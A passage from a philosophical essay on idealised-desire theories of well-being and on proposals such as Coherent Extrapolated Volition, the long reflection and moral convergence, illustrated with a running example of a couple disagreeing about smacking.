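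*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects the comparison itself. On this view, how good a life is for a person depends only on how she feels about it while she is leading it. The village girl's contentment then counts in full without an advisor's approval, but so does the contentment of a woman whose husband has slowly taught her to expect nothing.

### Why Colin should listen to Colin-Plus

Even if Colin-Plus could compare every life, Colin might not care what he thinks. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind such theories, that we shouldn't judge a life by ends completely alien to the person who leads it. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with them to understand how this makes them feel, so he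 may want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may care no more about his wish than someone who hates chocolate would care about a chocolate-lover's advice on pudding.

Sobel raised the possibility that the advisor, who knows so much more than the person he advises, would regard her life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage. The advisor might even think she would be better off dead.

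Railton tries to prevent this by asking A+ what he would want if he were in A's place. A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since he already has all of it, but he may still want A to want more. This works well for the chocolate case, because an advisor who loves chocolate can see that it would be wasted on someone who hates it. It helps less with brain damage, because the advisor has a low opinion of being in A's place. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside. He compares this to how asking people about their preferences can alter them, and concludes that we should be cautious about saying what someone's interests are, not that they have none.

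Railton also thinks that people care what they would want if they knew more. If Lonnie became convinced that he would want himself not to want the milk if he had all the facts, he would presumably feel that this counted against drinking it, though he might still crave it. The tactless woman may have no such reaction, and logic doesn't require her to, since Railton relies here on how people's minds usually work.

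Rosati also objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The tactless woman's advisor can therefore appeal to her wish to be kinder, if she has one, but otherwise the advice still won't move her.

Norlin points out that both of Rosati's arguments concern an advisor who knows everything about the options. They have much less force against one who knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes good conditions for judging as having the available information and not being distressed. An advisor with only this knowledge would be much more like the person he advises, but he would also miss more. For example, a Londoner in 1849 had no way of learning that the water from his street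 pump carried cholera, but drinking it was still bad for him.

Enoch asked in 2005 why these theorists idealise at all. He argued that if wanting something is what makes it good, there seems to be no reason to improve the wanting. By comparison, we replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, the reading would be right whatever the state of the battery. Sobel replies that informed desires are based on an accurate idea of what the options would be like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she prefers rinses her mouth between flavours so that other tastes don't affect her judgement. She does this without supposing that one flavour is best whatever she thinks of it.

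### Which idealised self

We know that rinsing the mouth improves a taste test because we know what the test is for, but we are much less clear about what would improve a whole person. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines this difficulty in idealising subjectivism, a view that had been roughly his own best guess. It holds that X is intrinsically valuable relative to a person A if and only if, and because, A would have certain evaluative attitudes towards X after some procedure of idealisation. These attitudes include desires, judgments and commitments, so the definition covers Ruth's opposition to smacking as well as Colin's liking for motorbikes. The words "and because" exclude the view that an idealised person merely detects a value that was already there.

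Carlsmith gives eight examples of mistakes that idealisation is supposed to correct. Only one is a simple factual mistake: Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Among the others, Betty supports a cause passionately, but would stop if she knew she was doing it to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. To correct this, idealisation has to favour one of her desires over the other, and more facts about her colleague may not settle which.

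Carlsmith contrasts humans with an imaginary robot programmed with the aim of making paperclips. Its designers could make it more intelligent and then check that it still had that aim. Nobody can check a human this way, because our values are messy and the procedure is supposed to determine what they amount to. So we can't reject a procedure for changing someone's real values.

He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He now regards that change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would think he had seen the truth. The theory has to say whether his idealised self has read it. Distrusting any influence that could have persuaded him of anything would not rule out the novel, which works because of its content. It would also cast doubt on people's attachment to whichever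 town they grow up in, which few of them regard as brainwashing.

Full information may also require a mind unlike any human one. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being urges him to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something no human could understand, and says it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or has become an alien.

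### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it, and full information is the most promising candidate. Someone who knew everything would have nothing left to learn. But he might have ended up with different values if he had learned it in a different order, as Frances and Leo did with the two arguments about chickens. And if facts can't determine what a person should want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't either. Requiring empathy or calm as well might settle more, but then someone has to explain why a calm judge is better than an angry one.

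Another way is to use whichever procedure the person himself favours. But Colin may be undecided about procedures too, and his preference may depend on what he has just read. Even if he is sure, following his preference gives his views about reflection a peculiar authority over everything else he cares about. If he learned that his favourite method would make him give up his closest friends, he might reasonably reject the method.

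The remaining way is to use the procedure he would favour if he were idealised. This is circular until someone says which idealisation to use, much like telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle the matter by a vote under the best system. Requiring only that a procedure win the approval of whoever comes out of it is far too easy a test, since the altruist who read the novel would recommend reading it.

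For each proposed procedure, we can also imagine a better one. If ten copies of a person thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check their work. Carlsmith doesn't see where this would stop, unless at some point further checking made no difference.

### What remains useful

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy about what their idealised selves would value. Some men are plainly bald, though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to count as bald. Similarly, none of Carlsmith's remotely plausible idealised selves wants to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do either. These selves may still be worth consulting even if they disagree about much else.

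This weakens Ruth's defence of what she did with Colin's savings. He might have given the money away after a year of reading and a visit to a malaria ward, or sold the car and bought a better motorbike after a year of riding with friends. Even if Ruth was right about what one better-informed version of Colin would choose, she had no grounds for treating that version as the real Colin.

Carlsmith treats his idealised selves as "candidate advisors" whom he may choose to follow or ignore. He trusts one of them, an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see other people's lives as vividly as his own but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and his confidence fades as the imagined selves grow stranger. A reader of his essay proposed idealising in small steps, with each improved self approving the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable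 for practical purposes.

A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow that idealised self. He thinks people partly create their values by making such choices, rather than only discovering what they would have valued anyway. This lets the friend reject a Voldemort, but it would also let the tactless woman dismiss an advisor who was right about her. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out what makes such a choice more than arbitrary, though he notes that the person making it is at least not indifferent between the options.

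### Comparing two people who each have several selves

If Ruth and Colin each have several idealised selves, it is hard to say what it would mean for their judgments to converge. Suppose Ruth's approval of smacking is 1 on a ten-point scale today and Colin's is 8. They could use any of three procedures, which would all eventually teach them both the same things, but in different orders.

| Where they start | Ruth ends at | Colin ends at |
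|---|---|---|
| With adults who remember being smacked | 3 | 3 |
| With the families of children killed on the road | 6 | 6 |
| Wherever each of them likes | 1 | 9 |

Each of the first two procedures brings Ruth and Colin to agree, but the two procedures lead to different answers. The third, which lets them start where they like, leaves them further apart than they are now. They therefore converge under most of the procedures, but that majority could disappear if we counted different ways of letting them start where they like as separate procedures. When both begin with the bereaved families, Ruth agrees exactly with Colin, but her answer is five points away from the one she reaches when she begins where she likes.

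Railton's theory avoids this problem as long as it is used only to determine what is good for Ruth and what is good for Colin. But anyone who claims that the two would agree has to say which of their idealised selves to compare. The comparison is simple on questions where every reasonable procedure leads Ruth to one judgment and Colin to one judgment, even if hers differs from his. For example, every plausible idealised version of Ruth or Colin would condemn the man who broke his son's arm.

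Ruth and Colin would first have to agree on a procedure for the smack at the roadside. Ruth would probably suggest starting with the adults who remember being smacked, and Colin would want to see the families first.

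## Proposals to act on humanity's idealised values

Someone who builds a machine to carry out people's idealised wishes has to choose a procedure before switching it on, while Ruth and Colin can keep arguing about where to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) described a goal for such a machine. He expected that people would one day build an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future. If its programmers gave it their own moral principles, everyone might have to live with their mistakes for ever, so he thought they should have it predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

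### From a request to a wish

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. A helpful machine would act on his volition. To find everyone's volition, it would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition matters because people form their views with other people, and a prediction about someone thinking alone would leave that out.

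The third condition draws on each person's own wish to be better. For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the machine would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. The programmers therefore do not have to decide which feelings are good. But if a man wished he were less squeamish about hurting people, the same condition would make his idealised self more ruthless.

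Many of these predictions would be shaky, and Yudkowsky names three problems they can have. *Spread* is unpredictability. Colin's extrapolated wishes have spread if he might end up for or against smacking depending on whom he met. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when he would complain whether or not the school punished his daughter. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to Colin as he is now. At a short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation, at a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance the wish would make no sense to him.

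### How much agreement the machine needs

"Coherent" in the proposal's name means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and that no strong disagreement counters them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but suppose the machine multiplied the number of people by how much they cared. If the 60 per cent cared to degree 1 and the 10 per cent to degree 7, the minority would win by 70 to 60. The machine would need a scale for comparing how strongly different people feel, and philosophers have long disputed whether there is one.

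He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought this would be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake.

Under the proposal, the machine should leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes about it conflict. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to cooking. People have different favourite dishes but agree that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the machine could prevent poisoning without choosing what people eat. The proposal therefore doesn't require unanimity, or even agreement on most questions.

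However, leaving a question alone isn't always neutral. If idealised humanity were divided over smacking, the machine might stop the man who broke his son's arm but leave lighter punishments to parents. Colin would be content with that, but Ruth would say the machine had let down every child whose parents agreed with Colin.

Yudkowsky expected more agreement than one might think, partly because knowledge and clearer thinking would remove some disputes. He also argued that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. This would favour kindness if hatreds were always mutual, but many groups have hated the same small minority, and their hatreds add up too.

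*CEV*, an online discussion named after the proposal's initials, includes the objection that coherence becomes harder to reach the further the machine extrapolates, because people have such different ideas of who they would like to be. The objector would rather find what people agree on first and extrapolate only that. The machine could begin, for example, with Ruth and Colin's shared wish for their daughter to be safe and unafraid. But it would then miss any agreement that people could reach only by first changing their minds.

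The machine might find that humanity wants nothing coherent. Yudkowsky insisted that it must not force an answer, though he would let it try a few plausible definitions of what people want. He was right to keep the number small, because each extra definition adds another chance of producing agreement by accident. If three definitions each had an independent one in five chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

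### Acting on wishes that nobody has

The presumption of agreement gave Ruth a reason to explain her view to Colin and to listen to his. Yudkowsky's proposal adds a claim to authority, because the machine would act on people's improved wishes even where these differed from their present ones. He denied that the machine's conclusions would have any "moral authority" and said that nobody who disagreed would be obliged to change their mind. But Colin would still have to live in the world the machine made, even if he disagreed with its conclusions.

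Yudkowsky thought that in everyday life, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should leave it there, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. Ruth broke this rule when she gave away the motorbike money. Yudkowsky exempted the machine because it would predict better and because some requests are fatal. Giving Fred a genie hardly helps him if it will grant a wish that he doesn't know will kill him. This is a good reason to prevent disasters, but Berlin would still say that predicting Colin's choice, even perfectly, is not the same as Colin making it.

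The proposal includes some protection against this. The procedure is only a starting point, and idealised humanity could replace it with a parliament, or with nothing. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and could stop the machine but not correct it. Even so, only idealised humanity could replace the procedure. He expected present people to take over by direct vote only once they knew enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

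Yudkowsky also worried that most people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. If 80 per cent of them didn't care about fairness, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the machine, because he thought that if he chose ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

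Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, suggests a check. The machine works out everyone's extrapolated wishes, and idealised versions of the people who contributed to the project then accept or reject the result as a whole. If they reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out the parts of anyone's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If the idealised contributors reject the new result too, the machine shuts down.

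The appealing justification for the check is that someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain if others disregard him. But the check also lets one group's idealised selves judge whether the rest of humanity is acceptable. Excluding the selfish parts is a thick condition, as Westermarck would have recognised.

Weighing wishes by bargaining has its own dangers. Arbital had relied on a kind of imaginary parliament, in which a minority that cared intensely about animals could spend most of its influence on protecting them. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in one version, where everybody has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would make the world hellish for everyone else, that this is 100 times as bad as a good world is good, and that anyone else would make the world good for all. The value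 of no agreement to an ordinary person is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary people would be slightly better off with nothing at all, which has a value of 0. The 1 per cent could therefore demand the whole future in return for not making it hellish. A note added in 2023 accepts that this is a decisive reason not to bargain from that starting point.

### Whose wishes count

Bostrom points out that "humanity" has no obvious boundary. The programmers would have to decide whether to include foetuses, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals, conscious computer programs and extraterrestrials. He considers starting with all living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes determine whether to add anyone else. Chickens could still be protected if they were left out of the first group, since idealised adults may care about them. But if the machine acts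 only where people broadly agree, a fairly small number of adults who didn't care about animals could block protection for them, and Bostrom warns that the result might be "morally rotten".

Arbital defends starting with living people. If animals deserve more weight, idealised human beings can give it to them, but if the programmers include animals from the start and this is a mistake, it may be impossible to undo. A wasp's extrapolated wishes might also be horrible. Arbital also argues that animals and dead people can't withdraw their support from the project. This may help to keep the peace, but as a moral reason it is backwards, because those who can't protest are the easiest to wrong.

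A commenter on the same page listed several alternatives to giving everyone alive equal weight. A rich woman might want people weighted by their present influence, an old-fashioned man might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter added that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Equal weights may therefore fail if the aim is to give nobody a reason to fight.

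Bostrom thought the proposal could still attract support from people with very different morals. He imagined a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would accept the other's values, or a compromise in which girls went to school up to fifteen. But each could agree to let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide, because each would expect people who knew more and reasoned better to come to share his view.

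Each of them claims that everyone's moral judgments would converge on what he already believes. They can't both be right, so they will probably stop agreeing about the procedure once one of them learns the result. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but trust the same experiments to settle it. That comparison assumes that idealised human wishes measure something as stable as an electron's mass. Bostrom also discussed telling the machine to do whatever is morally right, which would separate moral truth from human agreement. Its programmers would then have to hope that moral truth exists and that people could bear to live by it.

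### Taking time before deciding

People might prefer to do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first protect itself from catastrophes that could destroy it, then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it couldn't undo. He calls this second stage the long reflection. He thinks people should be confident enough about their broad direction before each irreversible step, but they don't all have to finish reflecting or agree on everything.

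This avoids Berlin's objection, because real people would change their own minds and nobody would act on the choices of imaginary people. But if the reflection lasted three hundred years, the people who reached a conclusion would not be the ones who began it. They would have grown up with the discussion far advanced, and might find some of Ruth's and Colin's concerns as hard to understand as most people now find duelling.

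The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection was a very bad idea. He reasoned that people who didn't want to wait could settle other planets or alter their own minds, so someone would need the power to stop them everywhere. Whoever had that power could also influence what people concluded. Ord's supporters can answer that a society could forbid a few irreversible acts and allow everything else, just as countries already ban some weapons. The society would still have to enforce the ban on people who thought reflection had gone on long enough.

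### Walks that start close together

The long reflection would be most valuable if people ended it with similar views and acted on them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill, who helped develop the idea, and Fin Moorhouse doubt that this would happen. They ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this outcome widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

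The motivation they have in mind is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Ruth gives money to a charity for children. If she would keep giving after learning that another use of the money was better, she cares about children but not about doing what is best as such. People like her could learn the moral truth without changing what they do.

According to the Forethought essay, people's agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good gives little reason to expect their moral views to converge, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter would both support building hospitals. But once everyone is healthy and technology can shape minds, the first may want to fill the world with a blissful state that contains hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly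 worthless.

People may also agree now because they have reflected little. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be close together whichever way they went, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they will end up far apart. Reflection might also change people's views in no consistent direction. If two walkers take each step in a random direction, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so they will typically be about ten times as far apart after 10,000 steps as after 100.

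This shows that similar views before reflection are weak evidence of similar views afterwards, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart. Walkers who wander across a hillside may still meet in the valley if they all prefer to go downhill. So whether reflection would separate people depends on whether anything draws them towards the same view.

Forethought also doubts that past moral progress shows such a pull. People raised with modern values tend to think that history has been heading in the right direction. Those values might have been less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Many groups also won better treatment by striking, protesting and arguing for themselves, which animals such as chickens are unable to do.

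### Doubts with and without moral truth

Moral truth is the obvious candidate for something that draws people together. The argument in the Forethought essay is that convergence is doubtful whether or not there is any:

1. If there are moral truths independent of people's attitudes, they are probably strange and a long way from what people now want.
2. So people might learn these truths without caring about them, or avoid learning them for fear of coming to care.
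3. If there are no such truths, nothing guarantees that people with different values and different ways of reflecting will reach the same view.
4. A future that achieves most of what is possible requires agreement on many details.
5. So in either case, widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is unlikely.

The second step covers two theories of moral belief. On one, believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, so a man who suspects that he ought to give away most of his income might prefer not to hear the argument for doing so. On the other, a person can believe that an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, so the same man can accept the argument and still keep his money.

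The first two steps look weaker over several generations. People who grow up with a moral view, such as the rejection of slavery, may have no contrary desire to overcome. If truths about distant strangers or conscious machines became as familiar, people might come to care about them too. But growing up with a falsehood could make people equally fond of it.

Someone who rejects the third step will probably appeal to human nature, as Firth did. The essay answers that human nature leaves too many "free parameters", or details on which views can differ. Two people who both became utilitarians and thought only pleasure mattered would still have to agree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People with other theories must also decide how to weigh different goods against one another. Methods of reflection differ too,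 for example in how much they rely on intuitions. More advisers wouldn't necessarily help, since each person might choose an AI adviser that shared his outlook, as politicians now choose like-minded advisers.

If a good future depended on 20 such details, and two people independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing about each one, the chance that they would agree about all of them would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The answers wouldn't be independent, since people who agree about one detail are more likely to agree about others. More importantly, two people who disagree about a detail may still think each other's worlds nearly as good as their own. The fourth step therefore relies on the claim, from an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A reader who doubts that claim can accept everything said about free parameters and still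 be far less worried.

Even if people agreed about what is good, they might not want to follow their improved selves. The essay suggests that many would see such a self as an undesirable alien, and Carlsmith raises the same worry. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife may suspect that after centuries of reflection he would no longer think her interests more important than a stranger's, and still buy the present. Wealth may not make people more generous either. The essay estimates that billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without shrinking them, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that amount.

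### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree about morality can still bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. Both think the world has improved, though neither has changed their moral beliefs. Similarly, if most people wanted a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies.

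Such bargains work best when people care about different things. Two groups that each want every temple for their own gods have little to offer each other, although they have more in common than either has with someone who only wants to protect forests. Ruth and Colin have the same problem with smacking. Colin could offer to give up the motorbike if Ruth let him smack their daughter, but she would be ashamed to accept.

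Even with trade, on this account, at least a small share of people must find the right moral view and care about it, though the share could be as low as one in a million if their bargains were good enough. They also need something to bargain with, so the plan could fail if a few people held all the power. Threats are another danger. If Bob can't bear cruelty to animals, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her, and she can demand more the more he cares.

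After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. The Forethought essay recommends acting mostly as if broad convergence were possible, rather than seizing as much power as possible for one's own values, which such a low estimate might seem to support. It argues that one person could make very little difference to the future if almost nobody would converge, but that much more would be within reach if humans, AIs and even aliens largely would. In that case, helping everyone to survive and reflect well would do more good than seizing power.

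This is a new defence of the presumption of agreement, based on what is at stake rather than on how likely convergence is. It gives people a reason to keep discussion open and avoid irreversible choices, but not to believe that they will agree, let alone to act as if they already had.

### Asking people which values are wiser

No machine can yet extrapolate humanity's wishes, but researchers have tried to learn more about people's values than an ordinary opinion poll can. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman described a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They deliberately chose three divisive questions put to a chatbot, including a request for advice about abortion.

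A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied, and wrote a short description of the value behind the answer. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether these people had become wiser. The researchers drew the results as a network, called a moral graph, with an arrow from each value to any that participants judged wiser. Most participants (89.1 per cent) felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

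Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named any experts beforehand. This partly answers Westermarck's challenge, since people who disagreed could still recognise someone else's view as wiser. But participants judged wisdom by the values they already had, and a language model had helped write the stories they judged. They could also agree about how to advise a frightened girl while disagreeing about whether abortion is wrong.

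In another experiment published in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for common ground more directly. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The group criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The research involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Like Fishkin's weekends, this measures the effects of a short discussion. A draft can also win support by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

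In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its written rules and changed some of the rules. The survey recorded people's present opinions and didn't try to improve them. The same year, Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of what people value, ones that separate lasting values from passing preferences. The paper reports no new trial like the one with 500 Americans.

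Ruth and Colin could try the interview. Ruth might say that a parent should notice when a child is frightened, and Colin that a parent should make sure a child learns where the danger is. Each might well call the other's value wise. They could draw an arrow from both values to a third, teaching a child about danger without making her afraid of her parents, which Colin would say his father did.
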